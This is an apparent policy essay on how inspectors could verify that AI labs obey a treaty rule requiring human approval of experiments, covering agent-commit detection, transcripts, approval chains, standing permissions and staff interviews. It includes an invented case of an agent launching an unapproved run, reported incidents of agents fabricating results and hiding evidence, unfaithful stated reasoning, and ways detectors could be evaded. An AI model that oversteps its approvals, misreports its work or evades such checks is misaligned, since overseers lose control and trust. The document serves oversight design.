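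Coding agents often identify themselves. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, developers propose commits through a pull request, which others can review before merging it into the main code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that Copilot, Devin and Google Jules open pull requests from their own bot accounts, while Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and usually Cursor work under the developer's account.

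Claude Code instead adds a line to the commit message naming Claude as co-author. Users can replace that line with any text, and Cursor users can turn off the equivalent line. Microsoft changed the default for naming Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases of its code editor. A missing line may therefore reflect only the software's default at the time. Codex leaves even less evidence, with a marker of any kind on fewer than 2% of its commits, according to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026).

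Agents can also leave traces in branch names, labels and templates. Devin's pull requests link to the session in which it did the work. A session link is the most useful of these traces for an inspector because it can lead to the agent transcript.

Researchers depend on such marks to count agents' work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) used branch names, labels, authors and co-authors to classify 115,771 of 336,041 merged Java pull requests (34%) as agent-supported. Counts like this are probably too low. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that at least 5% of 6,618 pull requests labeled as human in a widely used dataset disclosed an agent's help.

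When commits don't record whether AI wrote the code, a dispute about authorship can be impossible to settle from the repository. In one case, the maintainer of an open-source media player rejected a pull request that added 8,770 lines across 95 files, saying it was probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that AI tools had only autocompleted the code, and nothing in the commits showed who was right.

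### Detecting agents without the marks

In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the marks that identified agents' commits, then tested whether software could still recognise those commits. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 public repositories, including about 170,000 by five agents, and tested their detectors on repositories not used in training.

The best detector had an AUC of 0.859. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random agent commit higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But agents had written only 5.9% of the test commits, and only 33% of the commits the detector flagged were agents' work. It also missed half of the agents' commits. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol reached an AUC of 0.802 with 16 examples to learn from, about the same as the simpler detectors.

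Several of the study's findings are bad news for inspectors:

- The detectors relied mainly on the length of the commit message. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words and the typical human one had 10, so an engineer could weaken the detector by asking her agent to be brief.
- The code itself gave little away. A detector that saw only the code had an AUC of 0.716, which fell to 0.533 for Claude Code when the researchers compared commits of similar size.
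- Detectors did badly on unfamiliar agents. One that had never seen Claude Code found only 0.5% of its commits at the threshold that the researchers had chosen using other agents. A lab's internal agent would be just as unfamiliar to inspectors.
- Accuracy changed from month to month. One unchanged detector's AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August.

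Higher scores in other studies mostly come from easier tasks. Ghaleb reports an F1 score of 0.89 for telling agents' pull requests from people's, but on a balanced sample. Nearly all the evidence again came from the descriptions and commit messages. His earlier *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reached 97.2%, but only for identifying which of five agents had written a pull request.

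Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (*Who is using AI to code?*, 2025) trained a classifier to distinguish AI-written Python functions from human-written ones, and it achieved an AUC of 0.964 on single functions. For training data, they took functions that people had written, mostly in 2018, had one AI model describe each in English, and had another write a new function from the description. Each training example was therefore written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, whereas a real commit can mix the two. They used the classifier to estimate that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions from US contributors to GitHub in December 2024. An average over millions of functions can be useful even if many individual judgements are wrong, but inspectors have to judge individual commits.

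Mixed code was also a problem in a 2026 detection contest. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes an entry that classified code as human, machine, hybrid or deliberately disguised. The entry had an average F1 score of 0.686, did worst on hybrids and most often confused them with machine code. Another entry, described in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), recognised only 76% of the human code. At that rate, inspectors would wrongly suspect about a quarter of human-written code.

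In a lab where agents write most of the code, a detector's false alarms would matter less than the agent commits it misses. Horikawa and colleagues' figures imply that their best detector flagged about 50% of agents' commits and 6% of people's. If the same rates applied in a hypothetical lab with 1,000 commits, 800 of them by agents, the detector would flag about 398 agent commits and 13 human ones, so 97% of its flags would be correct. But agents would also have written 402 (68%) of the 589 commits it did not flag. The absence of a flag would therefore be almost no evidence for the lab's claim that a person wrote a particular commit.

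Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help decide which commits to review but cannot replace a record made at the time. They recommend that agents sign their work in a form that survives later edits and merges. An AI agreement could require such signatures.

### What Anthropic's 80% figure measures

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its attribution system has gaps and some of the remaining lines were generated automatically rather than written by people.

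Anthropic has given other figures. In January a spokesperson put the share at 70% to 90% (Fortune, 2026), and the company's leaders have estimated 90% or more if scripts and experimental code count. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that the company should specify exactly how it measures the share and what it includes. The footnote partly does this, but leaves out how Anthropic counts a line that Claude wrote and an engineer then edited.

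The sample rule covers experiments, but the code for a failed experiment may never reach production. The 80% figure could therefore leave out much of the work inspectors care about.

If agents write most of a lab's code, inspectors can't tell permitted research from restricted research by who wrote the code. An engineer can choose a method and settings, then have an agent write every line of the program. She designed the experiment, and the sample rule allows her to start it. Inspectors therefore have to ask who chose the research idea and what the code change does.

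People and AI agents can share the choice of idea. In an AI safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and agents designed every experiment. If such a project aimed to improve a frontier model, each experiment would need approval under the sample rule, even though people had set the project's direction.

An agent can also change the direction of a session that a person started. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher who accepts such a suggestion may commit the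 result under her own name, and the repository will not show where the idea came from. Sarma and colleagues describe gaps in reporting, including on how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas.

### Tracing one change to its origin

Suppose inspectors at the invented lab find a new setting in the flagship's training code that sorts the training data by difficulty. They start with the commit that added the setting to the main code and work backwards.

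| Record | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Merged commit 9d03, 24 March | Adds the setting to the flagship's training code, with the engineer as author and an agent as co-author |
| Pull request, 20 March | Combines 11 earlier commits into one; says that the change lowers the model's error; has no session link |
| Review, 20 to 24 March | An AI reviewer leaves nine comments about bugs; a second engineer approves without comment |
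| Team discussion, 5 March | The engineer posts the result of run 400 and proposes a larger test |
| First experiment, 3 March, 07:58 | Run 400 uses commit f27d |
| First appearance in the code, 3 March, 07:56 | Commit f27d adds the setting on the engineer's own branch |
| Messages and plans before 3 March | No mention of sorting data by difficulty |

The merged commit shows what the change does and which model it serves, but not where the idea came from, because the team combined 11 commits into one and the main history contains only the result. Inspectors would find f27d through the tracker or on the engineer's branch, if the branch still exists.

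The review adds little, because the reviewers were checking whether the code worked. Reviews of agents' code may not involve people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 58% of agent pull requests with a recorded review were reviewed only by other agents, although some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, and human review has become a bottleneck.

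The discussion is more informative because of its date. The engineer proposed the larger test two days after run 400, and nobody had mentioned the idea before that run, which suggests that the agent thought of it overnight. But she could have had the idea herself that evening and typed it into the agent's instructions, so inspectors would still need the transcript.

Suppose they then find a message from 27 February in which she suggests sorting the data by difficulty. That would show that the idea came from a person, but the agent may still have decided how to measure difficulty and when to run the test. The approval she signed at 18:40 covered only learning rates and batch sizes, so if the agent designed or started run 400, the lab broke the sample rule regardless of who had the idea.

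A more careful engineer could have copied the agent's code into a new branch, written a short commit message and committed it as her own work. Inspectors might notice that a complicated change had appeared in finished form, without any failed attempts. That wouldn't prove an agent wrote it, because some researchers clean up their own code before sharing it.

### AI review for treaty compliance

Inspectors could not trace every change by hand, but the AI-assisted code review Scher favours could pick out those that deserve attention. Companies already use tools such as Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot to look for bugs and security flaws, and he expects developers could adapt some of these tools to look for treaty violations.

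This kind of review suits a ban on particular topics, such as the one in the draft agreement. The software could flag a new training algorithm, or code for spreading a training run across unmonitored sites. In the invented case, it would flag commit 9d03 as a new way of ordering data. It could not determine from the code whether anyone had approved run 400, so under the sample rule it would mainly help inspectors choose which changes to trace.

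Inspectors could also check the software that launches jobs. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes a similar check for military drones. Inspectors would read only the code that controls a critical function, such as firing a weapon, and trace where that code gets its instructions. If instructions can come from code that inspectors are not allowed to read, they should assume that an AI could be sending them. At a lab, the critical function would be starting an experiment. Inspectors should assume that agents can start experiments if the job launcher accepts commands from programs they have not read. This check would require the lab to reveal its launcher but not its training methods.

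The reviewer needs to know which algorithms a lab already uses to recognise a new one. Labs keep many of their methods secret, so a method missing from the published literature may have been in use for years. Each lab could store a sealed copy of its code on the day the agreement took effect, and the reviewer could compare later changes with that copy. Inspectors would hold only a hash of the copy, which would let them detect any later alteration to it.

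Scher gives the example of a finding that a piece of code "implements a novel training algorithm". A rival who read this would learn that the lab has a new algorithm, even though the finding contains no code. Dozens of findings over a year, each with a date and a project name, could show which lines of research the lab was pursuing and which it had abandoned. The reviewer could reveal less by giving inspectors only a reference number and the treaty article concerned. The lab would then have to explain the change under managed access. However, inspectors would see less of the reviewer's reasoning, which would make its mistakes harder to notice.

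Even a perfect reviewer can examine only the code that the lab submits. Scher suggests keeping a cryptographically signed ledger of a lab's code. The ledger would show whether the lab had changed an entry, but not whether it had left code out.

A better test of completeness starts from the experiments. Suppose the invented lab's tracker shows that one month's runs used 3,100 different commits, and the AI reviewer has examined 3,060 of them. The lab would have to produce the other 40. This comparison would miss any run for which the tracker recorded the wrong commit or none.

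Scher would also require labs to submit all the code for training runs on monitored clusters. The scheduler could enforce this by computing a hash of each job's code and blocking the job unless the hash matched code the reviewer had already seen. The hash would also have to cover the settings files, since an agent can change an experiment completely by editing only those. Some jobs would still run unreviewed code, because a training program can get new code from an agent after the scheduler has checked the hash.

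## Agent activity logs and records of human approval

Run 400 at the invented lab tested sorting the training data by difficulty. Inspectors can't tell from the repository whether the engineer or her agent thought of this change, but the agent's transcript would show it if the lab kept all of it.

### What a transcript contains

A transcript opens with the agent's instructions, usually a standing text from the lab followed by a person's request. It then alternates between the agent's output and results from its tools. To edit a file or submit a job, the agent writes the exact command, called a tool call. The software runs the command and adds the output to the transcript as a tool result. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. A good log records the time and model version for each entry, and keeps every permission prompt with the person's answer.

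A single request can start many agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes subagents, which other agents started, in its count of how many agents OpenAI's researchers run at once. A parent agent starts a child with a tool call that contains the child's task. The child works in its own transcript and sends back a report, which the parent receives as a tool result. The parent's transcript therefore omits most of what the child did.

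Suppose the agent behind the 400 runs used two child agents, one to edit code and one to submit jobs. The second child's transcript opens with an instruction to submit run 400 with sorting switched on. The parent agent wrote that instruction, but an inspector who read only this transcript might think the engineer wrote it, because it appears where a person's request normally would. To find out who chose an experiment, inspectors have to trace the instructions from child to parent until they reach a message that a person typed.

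Inspectors can easily trace a child agent to the parent agent that started it if the child's record contains the parent's identifier. Otherwise they must match the wording and time of the parent's tool call with the start of a child's transcript, which is difficult when several parents hand out similar tasks. Agents that pass work to each other through a shared file may leave no link between their records.

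A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software often replaces the early part of a long session with a summary that the model writes. If the lab stores only the shortened version, the log may contain only the agent's paraphrase of the engineer's request. An agreement should require labs to keep the original entries too.

### Actions and stated reasons

The transcript is the most direct evidence of who chose an experiment because it records the person's request, the agent's proposal and the launch command in order. An inspector can search for the first mention of an idea, such as sorting, and see who wrote it. METR wants outside investigators of serious AI incidents to have complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

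Inspectors can use software to read some of the transcripts. Anthropic had a model classify transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, including by who made which decisions, and checked the results against usage data. But in those sessions a person gave directions along the way. In an overnight run with several layers of agents, a classifier would first have to follow the chain of transcripts.

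An agent's stated reasons are weaker evidence than its actions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then leaned towards "A" on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions for models trained to reason at length. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time. Newer models may give fuller explanations, but an inspector can't tell from the text alone whether an explanation is complete.

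Agents have also misled people about what they did. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and The Decoder notes that these included fabricated results and attempts to hide evidence of what the agents had done.

For the sample rule, this weakness matters most when inspectors try to establish an experiment's purpose. Tool calls record that the agent designed and started an experiment, whatever it wrote about its motives. But if the agent described run 400 as a test of the data-loading software, the inspector should check what the run measured and who used the result.

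Inspectors could partly check authorship by restarting the same model from the point in the transcript just before sorting first came up. If it proposed sorting in 30 of 50 attempts, the agent could easily have had the idea without help, though the engineer might still have suggested it in an unrecorded conversation. The lab would also need to have kept the old model, which it may have replaced several times since.

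### Rebuilding the approval chain

To find out whether a person approved an experiment, inspectors have to connect records from several systems. They can start with the job number in the scheduler and work backwards, but the chain is easier to follow in the order in which it happened:

1. **Instruction.** Find the person's message that began the work, and note what she asked for and what limits she set.
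2. **Proposal.** Find where the agent first described this experiment, and compare it with the instruction.
3. **Permission request.** See exactly what the agent asked to do, who answered and when.
4. **Code review.** Check that the commit the reviewer read is the commit that ran.
5. **Job launch.** Match the launch command in the transcript to the scheduler's record, and compare its time with the time of the approval.
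6. **Decision to continue.** Find out who read the result and decided to stop, repeat or enlarge the experiment. A larger test that an agent designs needs its own approval.

The table applies these steps to run 400. All the records are invented.

| Time | Link | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 18:32 | Instruction | The engineer asks the agent to look overnight for cheap improvements to the flagship's training, using a small model |
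| 18:36 | Proposal | The agent suggests up to 400 runs with different learning rates and batch sizes |
| 18:37 | Permission request | The agent asks to make those runs, at a cost of about 80 chip-hours |
| 18:40 | Approval | The engineer signs |
| 20:00 | Job launch | Run 1 |
| 3 March, 07:49 | New proposal | The parent agent tells a child to add a setting that sorts the data by difficulty |
| | New permission request | None found |
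| 07:56 | Code change | The child saves the change as commit f27d |
| 07:57 | Code review | An AI reviewer checks f27d for bugs and passes it |
| 07:58 | Job launch | Run 400, with the reference number of the 18:40 approval |
| 5 March | Decision to continue | The engineer posts the result and proposes a larger test |

Run 400 looks approved in the scheduler because it has a valid reference number. An inspector can see the problem only by reading the 18:37 request, which does not mention the order of the data. Neither later human decision supplies the missing approval, because the engineer's message on 5 March and the second engineer's approval of the merged code on 24 March both came after the launch.

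The missing request could mean that the agent never asked, that it asked through another channel, or that someone deleted the record. The transcript favours the first explanation. An agent that asks for permission normally has to wait for an answer, but this one went from the new proposal to the launch in nine minutes, while the engineer was probably asleep. The lab might still claim that she had approved the idea aloud the evening before. So that inspectors don't have to disprove such a claim, the agreement should state in advance that an approval counts only if the lab can produce a record made before the launch.

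### Testing whether the approver considered the request

A complete chain shows that someone clicked "approve". That person may not have thought about the request. Take an invented approver who signs off 300 experiments in an eight-hour day. Without any breaks, the time for each is

8 × 3,600 / 300 = 96 seconds.

Research on code review suggests that a person can check very little code in that time. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) draws on a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco Systems. Reviewers who went faster than about 450 lines an hour usually found fewer faults per line than average. At 450 lines an hour, a reviewer gets through 12 lines in 96 seconds. This figure is only a rough guide, because the publisher sold code-review software and someone who approves an experiment need not read every line. Even so, it is hard to believe that the approver examined 300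 substantial code changes.

Ninety-six seconds per experiment could be enough if the experiments were nearly identical. The approver might spend two hours studying their common design, which would leave 72 seconds per experiment to check for differences from it. Inspectors should therefore look at how much the requests differed as well as how quickly they were approved. They should also check the time for each request, because the average would be the same if the approver spent most of the time on a few experiments and only seconds on each of the others. These times are upper limits on how long the approver spent reviewing, since a request can stay open on a screen while the approver is away.

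The rate of refusal is another sign. If an attentive approver would turn down 2% of requests, and each decision was independent, the chance of no refusals in 300 would be

0.98<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.002, or about 0.2%.

A record of 300 approvals and no refusals would then be suspicious. But nobody knows the right refusal rate for a particular lab, and a good agent that had learned its approver's preferences might rarely propose anything she would reject. Requests she sent back with questions or changes would be better evidence of attention than the refusal rate alone.

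Inspectors could measure approvers' attention more directly by planting requests that plainly break the rules, with the launcher set to block those jobs. If an approver signed 15 of 20 planted requests, her other signatures would be little evidence that she had reviewed the requests. The lab's managers would have to agree to the test and keep it secret from the approvers, so it suits resident inspectors better than a visiting team.

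The approval record should include the text and code that appeared on the approver's screen, because what she saw matters as much as how long she looked at it. If she saw only "continue the data experiments", she could not have known what she was approving, even after ten minutes of thought. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), studied people doing a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was highly reliable but not perfect. Its users missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. An approver who reads only an agent's summary is in a similar position, and may miss whatever the agent leaves out.

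The timing of the approval is the easiest sign to check and the hardest to explain away, because a decision made after the launch could not have prevented it. A lab can more easily fake attention by telling approvers to leave requests open for five minutes or to refuse a few trivial ones each day. These habits would also leave patterns, such as waiting times that cluster just above five minutes, so inspectors should look at all these signs together.

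Labs will be under pressure to approve experiments quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the review bottleneck at Anthropic as a case of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process leaves the slower parts to limit its overall speed. If a person must approve each experiment, that approval could easily become the slowest part.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI grade autonomy

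Approval records cover single experiments, but labs have also begun to measure how independently their agents work overall. Inspectors could use these measurements to decide where to look. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the upper levels. The last column of the table applies the sample rule to experiments aimed at a frontier model.

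| Level | Role of AI | Effect of the sample rule |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | Does not apply |
| AL1 and AL2 | Assists a person | Usually no approval needed, because the person designs and starts the experiment |
| AL3 | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | Depends on who chose the settings and launched the job |
| AL4 | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | Approval normally needed before each experiment |
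| AL5 | Works with no person involved | Cannot comply, because nobody approves anything |

In August 2026 Claude worked at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", in 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 model-development tasks, which it sampled from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted the tasks into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the work, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades.

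This is a better method than asking staff how much AI helps them. An earlier Anthropic judgement about research autonomy relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised it, citing research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also treated the Slack polls behind the twelvefold productivity estimate as very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into their answers.

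An inspector could repeat Anthropic's measurement with access to the sampled tasks, the documents behind them, the grader's instructions and the same version of Claude. Anthropic believes that other labs could produce the index from their own data, with outsiders validating it (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). But the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*).

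Five inspectors could check the grades by hand in about two weeks, at an hour for each of the 378 categories. They would probably disagree most about the line between AL3 and AL4, which depends on how closely a person directed the work. A small shift in that line could change the 26% figure a lot, because so much of the work is at AL3 or above.

OpenAI used an AI agent to classify its researchers' sessions by whether the coding agent succeeded, how long the task would have taken a person, and whether anyone intervened. Over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, though the agent may have finished them much faster. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, and its usage figures cover most but not all agent use.

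This finding cannot show how many experiments had approval, because a person might correct a file name during a task that nobody had approved, or fully review a task beforehand and then never intervene. To repeat the measurement, an inspector would need the transcripts, the classifier and its definition of an intervention. The inspector could then use the classifier to check something more useful, such as whether a person had approved the experiment before the agent launched it.

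OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list of tasks to classify what its agents write, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. That fits its claim that people still set its research priorities. But OpenAI measured the share in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and an agent can choose a new experiment in one sentence and then write thousands of lines of code for it. The parent agent's decision to try sorting would add very little to such a count.

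Neither lab's figures can show whether it broke the sample rule. A category that Anthropic grades AL4 may include experiments that a person designed, and one graded AL3 may include an experiment that an agent launched alone. Outsiders also have reason to check the labs' own accounts. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, after seeing internal data, said Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated how much the company's research was accelerating. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises that embedded evaluators will monitor figures such as the automation index. Over time, this monitoring could show treaty negotiators how far outsiders' grades differ from the company's.

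The Indian Express reports that METR found AI mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers, but also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". If that happens, required approvals will be the only human decisions for inspectors to examine in a growing share of research.

### Standing permissions

Agents take far too many actions for people to approve each one. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company's monitoring software analysed more than a billion of their decisions. If one person can approve 300 decisions a day, Anthropic would have needed around 160,000 people to approve a billion in the month's 21 weekdays.

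Labs therefore rely on standing permissions, under which one approval covers many later actions. A user might let an agent run any command in a certain folder, or switch off all permission prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that as people gained experience, they let Claude Code run without manual approval more often but also interrupted it more often. They were still paying attention, but had moved from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong. That may be a sensible way to supervise an agent, but an interruption after the launch does not satisfy the sample rule.

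Inspectors need to separate permission to use a tool from approval of an experiment. Suppose the invented lab has a setting, dated 12 January, that lets agents submit any job on eight chips or fewer, and by 3 March agents have launched 9,400 jobs under it. Because of this setting, no permission prompt appeared before run 400. The setting has a manager's name on it, but the manager could not have approved an experiment that nobody had thought of by 12 January. If child agents inherit their parent's permissions, the setting also covers agents that no person started.

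For each standing permission, inspectors should ask who granted it, when it was in force, exactly what it covers and for a list of the jobs launched under it. They should also ask who can change it, because an agent that can edit its own permission settings can approve its own actions. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents inside labs already have insider-level access to sensitive code, data and models.

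Under the sample rule, a named person would have to give approval, so a lab could not argue that its automated monitor does so, though a monitor could check that a job had approval before it ran. Anthropic's monitor checks every agent action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000 in August. A separate system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious reach a person. Business Today gives the flagged share as one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies that there are 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week and that a person looks at about one in every one to two million. These systems look for dangerous behaviour, so they would probably pass a harmless-looking experiment that lacked approval.

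The engineer's approval at 18:40 was a fairly good limited standing permission. It named the two settings that could change and the number of runs. It failed because the launcher checked only the reference number. If the approval had also listed the permitted settings and the commit to use, the launcher could have compared every job with the list and refused run 400.

The same check would have stopped run 148, which contained the fix for the memory fault, and left eight chips idle until the engineer woke up. She could have avoided that by approving certain repairs in advance, such as splitting a batch to save memory. But each exception needs a precise description, because an agent allowed to change the code to fix a fault can also change the experiment.

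## Staff interviews

The hypothetical lab's records show when the engineer signed her approval, but inspectors would have to interview staff to learn what she thought she had approved, or whether her manager had told the team over lunch to stop requesting approval for small jobs.

Staff can explain the purpose of an experiment that appears in the tracker only as "test3". They can also describe decisions that nobody wrote down, and they may mention systems that the lab left out of its inventory. For example, a technician might complain about the cooling in a hall that the lab did not list.

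### The interview right in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may interview any of a facility's staff, but only with representatives of the inspected state present (Verification Annex, Part II, paragraph 46). The representatives may object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists that it is relevant, the question goes in writing to the inspected state, which answers instead of the employee. The inspectors may note any refusal in their report.

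Other paragraphs give the state more control. It provides or arranges interpreters, may observe everything the inspectors do, and can request copies of the information they gather about the site. An employee who wanted to reveal a violation would have to speak in front of an official, perhaps through an interpreter the official had chosen.

In an AI lab, staff testimony may be the only evidence of an experiment's purpose, and a written reply from the state is a poor substitute. The right to interview also covers only "facility personnel", which excludes an engineer who resigned last month. An AI agreement should extend it to anyone who has worked on the lab's declared systems in, say, the past two years.

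### Proposals for interviews at AI labs

Researchers who have adapted this right to AI disagree about how private the interviews should be. The inspections of AI developers in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) include semi-structured interviews, in which inspectors prepare topics but can follow up on the answers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer neutral locations and think countries could set up such interviews in less than a year. The table compares these proposals with two from earlier sections.

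| Proposal | Location | Protection for staff | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | The developer's site | Regular meetings, in case the employer blocks whistleblowers | Not specified |
| Scher and Thiergart | Neutral ground | Guarantees of privacy and safety | Not specified |
| Baker and colleagues | A building near the lab that the inspectors secure | Visits of equal length, so that nobody stands out | Interviewers could come from third countries |
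| Scher | Not specified | Asylum for whistleblowers and their families | Possibly the interviewee's own state |

The draft agreement of November 2025 also includes home-state oversight, which could stop a foreign inspector from offering an engineer money for training secrets. But a home-state official who hears the whole conversation can also punish the engineer for what they say, which defeats the guarantee of privacy that Scher and Thiergart want.

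Baker and colleagues offer a way to check interviewers' conduct without an official in the room. The two sides agree beforehand on what inspectors may ask and reveal, and employees can tell the lab if an inspector pressed them for secrets. The agreement should limit these reports to complaints that employees volunteer, or the lab could use the process as an excuse to question everyone about what they said.

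### Interviews in Iraq

UN inspectors in Iraq had a right to private interviews but could seldom use it. In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 allowed them to interview anyone without Iraqi observers, and to take interviewees and their families abroad. On 27 January 2003, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that inspectors had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad, and that all 11 had insisted on speaking at the government's monitoring directorate or with an official present. He suggested that those invited might want evidence that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike.

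Nuclear inspectors had the same trouble with recordings. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Council on 7 March that the first people they interviewed in private had insisted on taping the conversation and keeping the tape. A witness could use the tape to prove his loyalty, so anyone without one would look suspicious.

By then, Iraq seemed to be encouraging people to be interviewed without minders or tapes. Blix reported that 10 of the 38 people his inspectors had approached had accepted private interviews on his terms, seven of them in the previous week. He considered the interviews useful but doubted that anyone inside Iraq could speak free of pressure, and he planned to request interviews abroad. The inspectors left before any interviews abroad took place, and a US-led coalition invaded later that month. Iraq had named many people who took part in destroying its weapons in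 1991, but the interviews had not settled how much they destroyed.

Inspectors had extracted far more from Iraq in the 1990s, with the help of intelligence, sanctions and air strikes. Sellström (2021), a chief inspector there from 1994 to 2000, recalls in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that Iraq's declaration of its weapons programmes grew from three pages to more than ten thousand. He says his commission could still never guarantee that Iraq had complied.

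After the invasion, investigators did not find the weapons that the coalition had expected. The scientists' reluctance to talk alone had looked like concealment, but some of them may have feared their government. Inspectors at an AI lab should therefore be cautious about treating a refusal as evidence of guilt. They should also make private interviews mandatory for everyone selected, so that attending one reveals nothing about the person. If the interviews were voluntary, anyone who accepted would attract attention.

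### An interview round for the sample rule

Inspectors would first need a reliable list of staff, since a lab could leave out the people who know most. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the list with publications and social media, and checking that each person has the knowledge their job requires. Inspectors could also compare the list with the accounts in the lab's sign-in system.

Inspectors would choose some people to interview by name. At the invented lab, these would include the engineer, the second engineer who approved the merged code, and the manager whose name is on the standing permission of 12 January. They would choose others by job. According to Baker and colleagues, the staff who manage a cluster could know about undeclared work on it, while builders, guards, chip suppliers and finance staff could know about a hidden cluster. Recent leavers are also worth interviewing because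 the lab can no longer dismiss them, though some may still own shares in it or hold a grudge against it.

A random draw would supply the rest. Suppose the lab has 600 research staff, 12 of whom know that agents regularly run experiments without approval. If inspectors interview 60 people at random, they have about a 72% chance of meeting at least one of the 12. But that person may say nothing. If each of the 12 would reveal the practice in one interview out of four, whether on purpose or by a slip, the chance that inspectors hear of it falls to about 26%. Interviewing all 600 would raise it to

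1 − 0.75<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.97, or 97%.

This assumes that the 12 act independently, which they would not if the lab had coached them together. Ten inspectors each holding six interviews a day would need ten working days to see everyone. That is too long for a challenge inspection, but resident inspectors could easily spread the interviews over a year. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) proposes a similar scheme within one country, in which the US government would interview researchers at the top three to five developers perhaps once a month to spot dangers early.

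Neither side should control the random draw of staff to interview. Inspectors could number the names on the list, and each side could write down a secret number. Both would reveal their numbers at the same moment, and a program both had checked would use the sum to pick the names. Inspectors could then add anyone they had received a tip about without making that person conspicuous.

Many of the questions should have answers that inspectors can check:

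| Invented question | Whom to ask | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| What had you agreed to when you signed at 18:40? | The engineer | The permission request of 18:37 |
| When did you first hear of sorting the data by difficulty? | Both engineers | Team messages and the agent transcript |
| Which clusters have you repaired this year? | Cluster operators | The inventory and repair tickets |
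| Which systems could you still log in to in your last week? | Recent leavers | The inventory and sign-in records |
| Has anyone told you not to ask for approval? | Everyone | Other people's answers |

The checkable answers help inspectors decide how far to trust the same person on the last question, for which there may be no record.

To compare accounts of run 400, inspectors would interview the people involved at the same time, in separate rooms and without their phones. Each interview would start with an open question, such as how the idea of sorting came about, before the inspector showed any records. Suppose the engineer says she discussed sorting with her colleague on the evening of 2 March, while he says he first heard of it on 5 March. One of them may be lying or may have forgotten. The conflict does not affect the finding on run 400, because a conversation does not count as a recorded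 approval.

A cluster operator then remembers the manager telling him in January to let agents submit small jobs freely, because approvals were slowing everyone down. This matters much more than the engineers' disagreement because it suggests that the lab dropped approval on purpose, and it gives inspectors a reason to examine all 9,400 jobs that agents launched under the standing permission.

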